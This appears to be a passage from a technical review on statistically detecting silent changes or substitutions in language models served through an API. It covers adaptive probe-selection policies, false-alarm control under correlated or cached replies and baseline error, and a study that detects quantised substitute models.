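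Kartzman and colleagues do without a minimum shift. They note that an earlier policy by Xu and Mei needs one, and detects only increases in Gaussian data. Their own policy uses a generalised likelihood ratio, which is the largest log-likelihood ratio that an auditor can obtain for a probe by trying every changepoint and every size of shift. With $M$ probes, the auditor explores at query $t$ with probability

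$$\epsilon_t=\min\left\{1,\frac{M}{(t-\hat\nu)^{1/3}}\right\},$$

where $\hat\nu$ is the current estimate of the changepoint. Otherwise, the auditor sends the probe with the largest statistic. Before a change, the estimated changepoint keeps moving forward, so the auditor keeps exploring. After a real change it settles down, and exploration becomes rarer as the evidence accumulates.

The guarantee assumes that exactly one stream changes and that all streams share a known baseline. It uses a change at the start as a proxy for the worst case. The method works with Gaussian data and with yes-or-no outcomes. An auditor can also apply it to any score between 0 and 1 by replacing each score with a random bit whose probability of being 1 equals the score.

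In simulations with ten Gaussian streams, the delay was 3.0 times the theoretical limit at a threshold of 1,000 and 1.7 times at 10,000. The ratio falls towards 1 as the threshold rises, but even a threshold of 1,000 corresponds to a mean time to false alarm of roughly $10^{434}$ queries. At a more realistic threshold of $\log 3{,}000$, about 8, the delay grew in proportion to the number of streams, as it would with rotation.

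The realistic thresholds also need calibration. Kartzman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to the logarithm of the desired mean time to false alarm. With a target of 5,000, the simulated mean time was 4,532 for ten Gaussian streams and only 3,941 for one. Testing every possible shift makes it more likely that a chance pattern will look like a change.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a version of their policy for cases where both the baseline and the shift are unknown. Each probe needs its own generalised likelihood ratio, because replies to different probes follow different distributions and the auditor can't pool them to estimate a single shift. This version detected changes considerably sooner than rotation, but it has no proven guarantee yet.

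### Probes with different costs

All these policies measure cost by the number of queries, as if every probe cost the same. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) considers an observer who can choose between experiments of different quality and price, such as a video sensor and a cheaper motion sensor. For an auditor, the expensive experiment might be a question that requires a long answer, and the cheap one a prompt that requires a single token. The goal is to detect the change quickly while limiting the share of expensive experiments used before the change occurs.

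With two probes, the auditor starts with the expensive one and keeps using it while the sum of scores is positive. When the sum falls below zero, the auditor multiplies the shortfall by a chosen factor and uses the cheap probe until the scores from its replies bring the sum back above zero. The auditor can also cap the number of cheap queries in a row.

Suppose the expensive probe is the one that moves from 50% to 90% and the factor is 2. If the first reply is a B, the sum falls to −1.609, and the auditor doubles it to −3.219. While the model is unchanged, the cheap probe then needs at least 25 queries on average to bring the sum back to zero. Across all the ways the sum can fall below zero, at most about 14% of the queries before the change are expensive if the auditor sets no cap. A larger factor reduces this share rapidly.

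Lubenia and Banerjee prove that their method's detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the best probe. They extend the method to more than two probes and to periods when the auditor takes no measurements. The method assumes that every probe would reveal the change and that the auditor already knows which probe is best. It can therefore save money when the auditor has a known set of good probes, but it can't find the one sensitive probe among twenty.

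### The policies compared

| Policy | How the auditor picks the next probe | What the auditor must know | Guarantee on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Stays with a probe until its sum falls to zero | How each probe would react | First-order optimal if one probe reacts or all affected probes react equally |
| Epsilon-greedy | Explores at a fixed rate, otherwise trusts the leading scenario | A finite list of scenarios | Within a constant factor of the limit on average, not in Lorden's worst case |
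| Windowed Chernoff-CuSum | Trusts the best scenario for recent replies, with rare exploration | A finite list of scenarios | First-order optimal |
| Thompson sampling | Chooses at random, favouring probes that are likely to have changed | How each probe would react | None |
| Upper confidence bound | Sends the probe with the highest average score plus bonus, with restarts | How each probe would react | First-order optimal |
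| Decaying exploration | Explores less as evidence of a change accumulates | A baseline shared by all probes | Approximately first-order optimal if one probe changes |
| Unequal costs | Uses the expensive probe only while the sum is positive | Which probe is best | Within a constant of always using the best probe |

### What the guarantees are worth at 10,000 queries

The proof for Windowed Chernoff-CuSum requires a window that is short compared with $\log\gamma$, which is about 9.2 at 10,000 queries. The simulations use windows of 10 and 20, which are both longer. Even at the most extreme setting, $10^{16}$ queries, which is far more than an auditor could send, $\log\gamma$ is only 36.8, so the window of 20 is more than half as long. The simulations are evidence that the policy can work well, but the theorem doesn't explain their results.

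A short window also directly delays detection. In that simulation, the best stream provides 0.5 nats per observation, so an oracle would need about 18 observations to reach a threshold of 9.2. A policy with a window of 20 makes more initial random choices than that.

The appendix by Veeravalli and colleagues contains a bound that applies at any threshold, but it gives no useful figure for the twenty-probe example. The proof relies only on exploratory replies for information about the scenario. A random probe distinguishes between two scenarios only if it is one of the two probes on which they differ, so most exploratory replies help very little. The conditions of the proof hold only if each window contains about 590 exploratory queries, which would take 39 days at fifteen a day. A window that long would be no more than a tenth of $\log\gamma$ only if the mean time to false alarm exceeded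 $10^{2{,}500}$ queries. The policy should learn much faster than this, because it also uses the replies to the probes it selects deliberately.

The upper confidence bound has the same problem, even with the longer intervals that Huang and colleagues used in their simulations. Under their rule, the auditor restarts every 18 queries when $\gamma$ is 10,000. That leaves eight queries for adaptive choice among ten streams, but none among twenty probes. If the auditor always breaks ties in the same order, it never queries the last two probes on the list. A longer interval would fix this but move the policy further from the conditions of the proof.

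The decaying exploration policy starts reducing exploration too late. With twenty probes, its formula keeps the probability of exploration at 100% until 8,000 queries after the estimated changepoint, which is nearly a year and a half at fifteen queries a day. Random sampling would detect the shift to 90% long before then. The policy becomes adaptive only for changes so small that detecting them takes more than 8,000 queries.

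Epsilon-greedy detection adapts from the start, but slowly. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, each of the twenty probes receives an exploratory query once every 100 queries on average. Unless the auditor is already exploiting the affected probe, the average wait for its first exploratory query is therefore longer than the greedy rule's entire delay, which is at most about 93 queries. Learning from all replies would help, since the auditor could then drop a favoured probe as soon as its replies gave evidence against it.

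The greedy rule is therefore the best supported of these policies when the budget is small and the change strongly affects one probe. It is also the simplest. The other policies have a stronger case when an auditor expects several probes to react unequally, but the evidence comes from simulations with ten streams and a few patterns of change. Before choosing a policy, an auditor can run similar simulations with the actual pool, threshold and plausible shifts. Each step takes about a microsecond or less in Huang and colleagues' implementation, so 200,000 simulated runs of 100 queries would finish in under a minute.

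## False-alarm control when probe outcomes depend on one another

Every threshold so far assumes that, while the model is unchanged, each reply follows its probe's baseline regardless of earlier replies. Veeravalli and colleagues call this assumption conditional independence and leave the case where it fails to future work.

Replies from a real endpoint can depend on one another in four ways. The auditor may use earlier replies to choose the next probe, which leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact. The other three kinds of dependence break it. Replies may share a cause, such as server load, a cache or a hidden system prompt. They may be correlated over time, so that replies an hour apart are more alike than replies a week apart. Every test may also reuse the same estimated baseline, so the baseline's sampling error affects all of them.

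### Why adaptive choice is harmless

An auditor who keeps returning to suspicious-looking probes can cause ordinary tests to give too many false alarms. When Bortolato let Thompson sampling choose among three options, repeatedly recomputed t-tests gave false alarms in 39% of runs. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because, if the model hasn't changed, each new ratio has an expected value of 1 whichever probe the auditor chooses, so choosing probes based on earlier results can't raise the expected value of the ratios' product.

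Let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio of reply $n$, using the two distributions that belong to the probe the auditor sent. If the model is unchanged, its average given everything that came before is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_n\mid\text{past}]=\sum_x f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=\sum_x f_1(x)=1.$$

For the probe that moves from 50% to 90%, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1 when the two replies are equally likely. For a probe that moves from 20% to 60%, the ratios are 3 and 0.5, and their weighted average, $0.2\times3+0.8\times0.5$, is also 1. The average is 1 whichever probe the auditor sends, as long as the auditor chooses it before seeing the reply.

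The proof by Veeravalli and colleagues uses the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, $R_n=(R_{n-1}+1)L_n$, here started from $R_0=0$. Expanding this gives a sum with one term for each possible changepoint, and each term is the product of the likelihood ratios from that point on. When the CUSUM $W_n$ is positive, $e^{W_n}$ is the largest of these terms. All the terms are positive, so $R_T\ge e^{W_T}\ge e^b$ at the time $T$ when the CUSUM reaches its threshold $b$.

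Because $L_n$ averages 1, $R_n$ rises by exactly one per query on average if nothing has changed. The difference $R_n-n$ is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Stopping a martingale at the alarm doesn't change its average, so $\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\mathbb{E}[T]$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathbb{E}[R_T]\ge e^b.$$

With $b=\log\gamma$, the mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$. If the alarm might never come, the mean is infinite and the requirement still holds. The calculation doesn't depend on the policy, so the result holds for every policy, including those that choose probes based on the CUSUM.

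The argument also holds for twenty separate CUSUMs with the same threshold, because when each probe has its own $R$, a query still raises the sum of the $R$ values by one on average.

### Fair bets from a trusted copy

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model may be able to draw replies from it without knowing their probabilities, which rules out computing $L_n$. Bortolato's method replaces the likelihood ratio with a bet that needs only samples. The auditor chooses a probe and a score $T$, a positive function that is larger for replies more typical of a changed model. The provider returns the reply $x$, the copy returns $M$ replies $y_1,\dots,y_M$ to the same probe, and the bet pays

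$$E=\frac{(M+1)\,T(x)}{T(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}T(y_j)}.$$

If the provider still runs the same model, its reply is one of $M+1$ interchangeable draws. The reply's expected share of the total score is therefore $1/(M+1)$, so the bet's average payout is 1. Multiplying the payouts gives an e-process, which Bortolato proves is valid for every policy, every score fixed before the reply and every $M$. A poor score or a small $M$ only slows detection. For small changes, the evidence grows at $M/(M+1)$ of the rate possible with unlimited replies from the copy, which is half that rate with one reply and 90% with nine.

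The same bets can replace $L_n$ in the recursion for $R_n$, because the martingale proof requires only that each factor average 1. This turns the e-process into a changepoint test whose mean time to false alarm is at least its threshold.

Controlling false alarms this way requires the copy to answer the same probe that the auditor sent. Suppose the unchanged model answers A 90% of the time on one probe and 10% on another, and the auditor compares each reply with the copy's replies to one of the two probes chosen at random. On average, half of the copy's replies will then be A. If the policy settles on the first probe, the evidence can grow by $D(0.9\|0.5)=0.368$ nats per query, as it would if the model's rate of answering A had risen from 50% to 90%. The auditor would raise an alarm after about 25 queries even though the model had not changed.

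Bortolato shows that false evidence can grow at a rate as high as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true replies and the reference. When the reference mixes $K$ probes equally, this rate is at most $\log K$ per query. In her simulation with three options, the test gave false alarms in 2.8% of runs when the simulator followed the chosen option and in every run when it ignored the choice. Ignoring the choice also produced a false alarm in every run of her language-model audit.

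The copy also has to start from the same state. In her simulated insulin trial, a simulator that ignored each participant's history led to false alarms in 95% of trials, compared with 2% for one that used it. For a language model, the state includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the provider's hidden system prompt can't reproduce that state.

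### Replies that share a cause

In their theory of border inputs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues assume that replies are independent to keep the analysis tractable. If a cache makes replies dependent, the CUSUM can raise false alarms far too early. Suppose a provider stores finished replies for a day, so that fifteen identical probes all get the same answer, and each day's answer is equally likely to be A or B. The long-run share of As is 50%, so the baseline is correct. One day of As raises a CUSUM built to detect a shift to 90% to 8.8, and an A at the start of the next day takes it over the threshold of 9.2. It takes six days on average to get two such days in a row, so the false alarm comes after about 76 queries on average, although the threshold was supposed to guarantee at least 10,000.

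Milder dependence also breaks the proof. If server load raises the share of As to 60% on half of the days and lowers it to 40% on the others, a day's fifteen likelihood ratios have an average product of

$$\tfrac12\,(1.16^{15}+0.84^{15})\approx 4.7$$

instead of 1. Each ratio is still fair on its own, but after a few replies the day's load has become partly predictable, and the later ratios are no longer fair given the earlier ones.

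Load affects replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

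The noise arises because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same replies. Probes that arrive under the same load can therefore receive the same disturbance, so the noise is not independent from one request to the next.

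Other parts of a serving system add to this. *Vosti* (2026) lists how a server splits long prompts and whether it retains or recomputes earlier results. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) adds queuing, mixed hardware and traffic shaping, and notes that these mechanisms differ between providers and can change over time.

The most sensitive probes are also the most exposed to serving noise. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying batches of other requests, using four models on four kinds of chip. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Larger batches caused more variation. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, but converting them into probabilities magnifies the fluctuation when competing tokens have similar logits.

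Lowering the temperature further magnifies the effect of load. If load shifts the gap between two tied logits by 0.01, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature 0.01. A low temperature therefore makes a border input sensitive to load as well as to tiny changes in the weights. An ordinary prompt with one clearly favoured token is much less sensitive to both. For example, the first token of the Feynman reply never varied.

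Providers could remove most of this noise by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were identical. But on a smaller Qwen model, a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved version of one routine. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the serving programs SGLang and vLLM have since adopted this approach. However, *LLM-42* (2026) found one such routine up to seven times slower than the usual version. It also describes deterministic serving as largely confined to debugging and verification, so auditors should still expect noise for now.

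### Correlation over time

A shared cause that persists between queries makes successive replies correlated, even if the auditor sends the queries hours apart. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave the same physics task to one fixed version of GPT-4o and averaged ten scores at each time point. The averages varied noticeably between days of the week but hardly between whole weeks, and the pattern within a day differed by weekday. The study covers only one task on one model, so it is weak evidence of how large such cycles usually are.

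When replies vary in a regular cycle, a baseline collected at an untypical time can cause false alarms. If all the reference replies come from a quiet Sunday, the test may raise an alarm on Monday only because traffic has increased. Spreading them over a full week corrects the average, but busy hours will still produce runs of similar replies, which a CUSUM treats as independent evidence.

Chauvin and colleagues compare adjacent 24-hour windows of log-probabilities. Each window covers every hour of the day once, so a daily cycle largely cancels out, though a difference between Sunday and Monday does not. Successive comparisons also share 47 of their 48 replies, so one unusual stretch can keep the statistic high for many hours. The hourly results are therefore not independent tests, which is another reason for the strict threshold the team uses.

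### One baseline for every test

Even perfectly independent replies cause false alarms if the baseline is wrong. With 50 reference replies and a true share of 50%, the estimated share has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Suppose the auditor's estimate is one standard error too high, at 57%. To the test, the unchanged model now looks like one that has moved from 57% to 50%, and the evidence for this imaginary change can grow by up to

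$$D(0.5\|0.57)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.57}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.43}=0.0099\ \text{nats per query}.$$

At a threshold of 9.2, the alarm comes after about 930 queries, or two months at fifteen a day. Running the copy on the wrong probe causes the same failure faster. In both cases, the true replies differ from the reference, so the evidence keeps growing. In a test of one reply, a reference that is off by seven percentage points can raise the false-alarm probability by at most seven points. In a sequential test the error compounds, and Bortolato concludes that any discrepancy, however small, eventually causes a false alarm.

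How fast false evidence grows depends mainly on the number of reference replies, $n$. For a probe with two possible replies, one of which has true share $p$, the squared error of the estimated share averages $p(1-p)/n$, and the information from a small shift is the squared shift divided by $2p(1-p)$. The false evidence therefore grows by about $1/(2n)$ nats per query on average, whatever the value of $p$. To keep it below one nat over 10,000 queries, the auditor would need 5,000 reference replies for that probe, which would take 11 months to collect at fifteen a day.

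These rates apply to tests that can adapt to a shift of any size in either direction. A CUSUM built only for a rise to 90% is less vulnerable to errors in the baseline estimate. If the estimate is 57%, its false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the true share is further from 90% than the auditor thinks. If the estimate is 43%, false alarms become roughly ten times as frequent, but the sum still drifts downwards, so the error does not make an alarm inevitable, whereas it does for an adaptive test.

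The problem has little effect on short studies. In the 23-day live test of B3IT, each border input received 69 replies after its baseline, so an error of this size could contribute at most 0.7 nats.

### Derivation: exploitation favours the worst baseline

Baseline errors do more damage when the policy exploits what it has learned. Let $p_a$ be the true distribution of replies to probe $a$ and $\hat p_a$ its estimated baseline, and suppose that nothing ever changes. A test that learns the true distribution gains, on average,

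$$g_a=D(p_a\|\hat p_a)$$

from each reply to that probe. This is never negative, and it is zero only if the baseline is exactly right. If the policy devotes a fraction $\pi_a$ of its queries to probe $a$, the evidence grows at the rate

$$\sum_a\pi_a g_a\le\max_a g_a.$$

An exploiting policy is designed to send the probe with the highest average score. This is the most sensitive probe after a real change, but when nothing has changed it is the probe with the largest $g_a$, whose baseline is most wrong. A policy that is better at finding informative probes therefore accumulates false evidence at closer to the maximum rate.

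With 50 reference replies per probe, $100\,g_a$ is approximately distributed as the square of a standard normal variable, which has mean 1. The largest of twenty such squares has a median of about 4.5. An auditor who rotates through twenty probes and adds up all the evidence therefore gains 0.01 nats per query and raises a false alarm after about 920 queries. An auditor who finds the worst probe and repeats it gains 0.045 nats per query and raises a false alarm after about 205 queries, plus the time spent finding that probe. If the search is quick, repeating the worst probe brings the false alarm forward from two months to a little over two weeks.

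Restarting the policy's estimates at intervals doesn't help, because the error is in the baseline and the policy will run into it again. The auditor also can't identify the problem from the replies alone, because a wrong baseline looks exactly like a real change that happened after the baseline was collected and before the first query.

### Remedies

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can avoid reusing a baseline by sending each probe to both the copy and the provider. Every probe then gets fresh reference replies, so sampling errors average out instead of accumulating. The extra queries run on the auditor's own hardware and don't count towards the provider's limit.

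However, a copy on a quiet machine isn't subject to the provider's load. If load raises the provider's share of As on a tied probe to 55% while the copy stays at 50%, the evidence grows by 0.005 nats per query and causes a false alarm after about 1,840 queries. A copy doesn't help with cached replies either, since a score that has learned to predict a repeat of the provider's last answer will keep growing. For a closed model, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy.

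Block-wise tests handle dependence by treating replies that may share a cause as one observation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this approach to compare models on benchmarks in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. Replies within a block can depend on each other in any way, but the blocks must be independent of one another. In their simulations, when replies within a block were correlated, a method that treated every question as independent exceeded its permitted error rate, while the block-wise method stayed within it.

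An auditor could treat each day as a block and bet on the day's share of As, $\bar Y$. With a baseline of 50%, the factor $2\bar Y$ averages 1 no matter how the day's fifteen replies depend on each other. In the cache example, it is 2 on A days and 0 on B days. The mean time to false alarm is now measured in days, so 10,000 queries become 667 days and the threshold falls to $\log 667=6.5$. After a shift to 90%, each day adds about 0.58 nats and the alarm comes after about 11 days, compared with under two days for a CUSUM on independent replies.

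The blocks must also be long enough to cover a disturbance, so one that lasts a week requires weekly blocks, which delay detection further. Gao, Zhang and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache or other provider state, and that this sharing can't be detected from the finished scores. As a fallback, they treat each complete run as one block. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, this version hadn't certified the four best models after 20 runs, whereas the version with finer blocks certified them after four runs.

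A wider null hypothesis allows for error in the baseline itself. Instead of comparing replies with exactly 50% As, the auditor treats any share up to some limit as unchanged and calculates the likelihood ratio against that limit. The average ratio is then at most 1 for every permitted share, and the martingale proof still gives a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. With an estimated baseline of 50% and a shift to 90%, the costs are moderate:

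| Highest share treated as unchanged | Allowance for error | Information per query | Delay in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.368 nats | 25 |
| 57% | One standard error | 0.265 nats | 35 |
| 64% | Two standard errors | 0.179 nats | 52 |
| 71% | Three standard errors | 0.107 nats | 86 |

An exploiting policy selects the probe with the worst baseline, so the allowance has to hold for the whole pool. Three standard errors cover all twenty probes at once with a probability of about 97%. However correlated the replies are, this also protects against load and daily cycles, provided that they never push the share past the limit. It doesn't protect against the cache, because the next reply is certain once the auditor has seen the first.

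The main drawback of these allowances is that the auditor can no longer detect small changes. A shift from 50% to 55%, for example, lies inside even the narrowest of them. This matters less for a probe with a sharp tie at low temperature, because a typical change breaks the tie completely.

For an auditor with a few queries a day and no trusted copy, a wider null is probably the best first choice, since it adds ten to sixty queries at detection and requires none beforehand. Whole-day blocks are worth the longer delay if repeated probes return suspiciously uniform answers.

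### When correlation between probes helps

Correlated noise causes false alarms, but a change that affects several probes together is easier to detect. In the model used by Veeravalli and colleagues, a single unknown parameter can determine the replies to every probe, so the reply to one probe also gives information about the others.

Suppose the pool of twenty consists of five probes on each of four topics, and a change moves all five probes on one topic from 50% to 90%. The auditor can keep one CUSUM per topic instead of one per probe. Rotation then detects the change in about 100 queries instead of 500, and the greedy rule in at most about 36 instead of 93. These savings depend on grouping the probes correctly. If only one of the five probes reacts, the other four lower the topic's sum, and the auditor may miss the change.

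Shared noise can also be useful if the auditor can subtract it. Suppose that load moves the log-probabilities of two prompts together, with a correlation $\rho$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between them has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

which is smaller than the variance of either prompt alone if $\rho$ exceeds 1/2. At a correlation of 0.9, subtracting one from the other cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The second prompt then acts as a control, but it has to be one that the change affects differently, or the subtraction will remove the change along with the noise. The method offers little when the provider returns only tokens, because most of the noise then comes from sampling each token separately, and a control can't cancel it.

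## Applying adaptive choice to prompts for language models

The policies for choosing the next probe all start from a fixed list, such as ten data streams or 25 locations. An auditor of a language model has no such list, because there is always another prompt they could write. Somebody has to find or write a pool of prompts before a policy can choose from it, and if a change doesn't affect the model's responses to any of them, no policy can detect it.

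However, prompts can be grouped. A safeguard that alters the reply to one question about pretraining will probably alter the reply to the next one too. If the auditor treats all such questions as a single arm, the bandit term for an option, then each reply is evidence about the whole group. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses topic areas as arms in this way to search for a model's failures. It arranges them in a tree and picks among them with upper confidence bounds, where the reward is the rate at which probes on a topic uncover failures. This reward is wrong for detecting changes, since a topic on which the model has always failed would keep paying well. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. After $n$ choices, a topic whose failure rate is $\Delta$ below the best has received at most

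$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

probes on average. With a gap of 20 percentage points and 1,000 choices, this comes to 1,386, so the bound rules nothing out.

A small set of prompts can cover a large one if the auditor knows how replies to different prompts are related. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives such covering sets for several kinds of bandit problem. If the average outcome is a linear function of $d$ known features, $d$ linearly independent actions are enough, because any change in the function must alter the average for at least one of them. For prompts, the features could be the coordinates of an embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning. But an embedding with 768 coordinates would require 768 prompts, and sending each one once would take 51 days at fifteen queries a day.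 If the auditor assumes only that similar prompts have similar averages, the covering set becomes a grid, and a grid with three points along each of ten dimensions contains 59,049 prompts.

Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that a covering set also doesn't guarantee that the shift on any of its members is large enough to detect. It's doubtful that either the linearity or the smoothness assumption holds for language models, since a backdoor that needs an exact trigger phrase satisfies neither. Even within one subject, members of a group can shift in opposite directions, as Cacioli's exam questions did when Llama was upgraded, and then the group's average hides the change.

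### An audit with four random-output prompts

Bortolato ran the most direct test of adaptive prompt choice so far. Her auditor checks whether an API serves Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 8 bits per weight, as advertised. The four prompts ask for eight random digits, an integer between 1 and 100, a colour, or six coin flips. None has a right answer, so the auditor can detect a substitute only by how often it gives each reply.

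The substitutes are the same model at 4 bits and at 3 bits, and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They answer either 30% of all queries, or half of the colour and number queries and none of the others. In a final scenario, the API answers every query with a "sharpened" version of the advertised model that favours its most common replies, much as a lower temperature would. This raises the share of the most frequent colour from 23% to 44%.

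For every query, the auditor also draws eight replies to the same prompt from a local copy and places a fair bet on how the API's reply will differ from them. After sending each prompt twice, the auditor chooses as follows:

1. If any prompt has received less than a tenth of the queries, send the least used one.
2. Otherwise, send the prompt with the highest value of

$$\bar g_k+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_k}}.$$

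Here $t$ is the number of queries so far, and $n_k$ is the number of times the auditor has sent prompt $k$. $\bar g_k$ is the average of $\log(\tfrac12+\tfrac12E_i)$, the log growth in the auditor's wealth when it stakes half on a bet that multiplies the stake by $E_i$. The rule therefore favours prompts on which the auditor has been winning its bets and prompts it has rarely sent.

The table gives the median number of queries before an alarm for two of the five betting methods that Bortolato compared. One learns how to bet during the audit, while the other, which follows Forré and Brenner, learns in advance from the 4-bit substitute's 500 replies to each prompt. If some runs raised no alarm within 400 queries, the percentage that did is shown in brackets.

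| What the API serves | Learns during audit, random prompts | Learns during audit, adaptive prompts | Trained in advance, random prompts | Trained in advance, adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, 30% of all queries | 255 (72%) | 218 (96%) | 44 | 41 |
| 4-bit, half of colour and number queries | 219 (83%) | 136 | 39 | 30 |
| 3-bit, 30% of all queries | 209 (96%) | 162 (99%) | 72 | 50 |
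| 0.5B, 30% of all queries | 123 | 109 | 70 | 48 |
| 0.5B, half of colour and number queries | 77 | 52 | 59 | 23 |
| Sharpened model, all queries | 86 | 78 | never | never |

Adaptive choice helped every method in every scenario that the method could detect. The largest reduction in queries was 61%, from 59 to 23, for the method trained in advance. The method that learns during the audit needed 9% to 38% fewer queries. The medians understate its gain on the 4-bit substitute because they exclude runs without an alarm. When the substitute answered 30% of all queries, adaptive choice cut the share of such runs from 28% to 4%. The auditor learned to request colours more often because the substitutes differed most on those prompts.

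A saving of 61% is close to the most one could expect from this rule. The rule reserves a tenth of the queries for each of the four prompts, so the best prompt gets at most 70% of them, compared with 25% under an equal split. If the other three prompts produced no gains or losses, this would cut the number of queries by 64%.

The failures in the last row come from how the methods bet, not from the choice of prompts. The method trained in advance bets that replies will look like those of the 4-bit model, but the sharpened model's replies are closer to the original's than to that substitute's, so the method loses wealth on every prompt. Another method, SLICE, estimates what share of the replies comes from the known substitute. Its estimate was zero, so it stopped betting. Bortolato averaged the wealth of the two methods in the table, which still gives a valid test. The combination detected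 the sharpened model after 95 queries and was within 16 queries of the faster method in the other scenarios.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit tested a fixed identity, with the substitute present from the first query, so it did not include a long period before a change. Such a period would affect the learning as well as the alarm. The method that learns during the audit uses all past replies, and those from before a change would lead it not to bet. After 1,000 unchanged replies to a prompt, it would need roughly 1,000 changed ones to move its estimate halfway to the right bet. An auditor watching for a changepoint would have to restart the learning at intervals or discard old replies, and Bortolato tested neither for this audit.

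The threshold was also low. A 5% false-alarm probability requires a wealth of 20, whose natural logarithm is 3.0. A mean time to false alarm of 10,000 queries requires a wealth of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2. Once the auditor has learned how to bet, a test with the higher threshold would need about three times as much evidence.

The replies were real, but Bortolato drew them from stored pools and simulated the routing, so the results don't reflect serving noise or caching. The rule for choosing prompts also works only for small pools. With ten prompts, reserving a tenth of the queries for each one leaves none to allocate, and with twenty it is impossible. A larger pool would need a much smaller reserve, and the initial round of trying every prompt would take longer. When the forecast is already good, Bortolato suggests instead sending the prompt on which the forecast differs most from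 the local copy. This resembles Windowed Chernoff-CuSum, where the auditor also relies on the current best estimate.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the arms need not be listed in advance. Its auditor bets against any sufficiently common group of inputs on which the model seems to do badly, and can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But the null hypothesis is that every sufficiently common group meets a performance threshold, so the test would flag a model that had always done badly on one group and miss a decline that stayed above the threshold.

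### Measuring a shift is a different task

Treating groups of inputs as arms predates most of this work. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial services for sentiment analysis, facial emotion recognition and speech recognition in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech recogniser fell by 7 percentage points on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five".

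To measure such shifts cheaply, they built an algorithm called MASA. It divides a labelled dataset into groups by true label and difficulty, and estimates the confusion matrix, which records how often the service gives each answer to inputs with each true label. After two samples from every group, the next one comes from the group with the highest value of

$$\frac{p_g}{N_g}\left(\hat\sigma_g+\sqrt[4]{\frac{a}{N_g}}\right),$$

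where $p_g$ is the group's share of the dataset, $N_g$ is the number of samples so far, and $a$ controls exploration. The uncertainty $\sigma_g$ is the square root of the probability that two replies from the group differ. The ideal allocation is proportional to $p_g\sigma_g$, and MASA approaches it as the samples accumulate.

MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer samples than uniform sampling to estimate the shift to within 1% with 95% confidence. It still needed between 1,100 and 10,300 samples, which would take from 73 days to nearly two years to collect at fifteen a day.

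MASA favours groups with varied replies, whether or not they have changed, because those are the hardest to measure. An auditor who wants an early alarm should favour groups whose replies have become improbable under the baseline. Suppose two groups are equally large. The model gets half of the first group right both before and after the change, while its accuracy on the second falls from 99% to 90%. The ideal allocation for measurement sends 62.5% of the queries to the first group, whose replies provide no evidence of a change. Each reply from the second group provides 0.144 nats of evidence on average.

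| How the auditor divides the queries | Share for the changed group | Delay in queries |
|---|---|---|
| All to the changed group | 100% | 64 |
| Equally | 50% | 127 |
| In proportion to uncertainty, as for measurement | 37.5% | 170 |

In this example, the best allocation for measuring the shift detects it later than plain rotation does.

The two goals don't always conflict, though. For a probe with two possible replies, a small shift of a given size in their probabilities provides the most information when the model is nearly certain. But if one reply has probability $p$, a change that moves the gap between the logits by $\delta$ shifts that probability by only about $p(1-p)\delta$ at temperature 1, so the information is about

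$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{2},$$

which is largest when the replies are evenly split. Small changes in the weights are more like the second case, where uncertain prompts are also the sensitive ones. Faults that produce replies the healthy model almost never gives are more like the first.

### Deciding which probes to build

Some probes take much more work to prepare than others. A one-token prompt takes almost none, while a probe for the Claude Code fault in idle sessions would need a working session and a pause of more than an hour. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, separate this one-time work from the work of sending queries. To identify a model from a known list, they look for the set of probes that takes the least work to prepare and in which every pair of models differs clearly on at least one probe. They prove that finding this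 set is a weighted set cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. An adaptive test then chooses among the probes that the evaluator has built.

To detect a change, the auditor could replace the list of models with a list of feared changes. The probes would then only have to distinguish each change from the baseline, not from the other changes. With four feared changes, that means four comparisons instead of ten.

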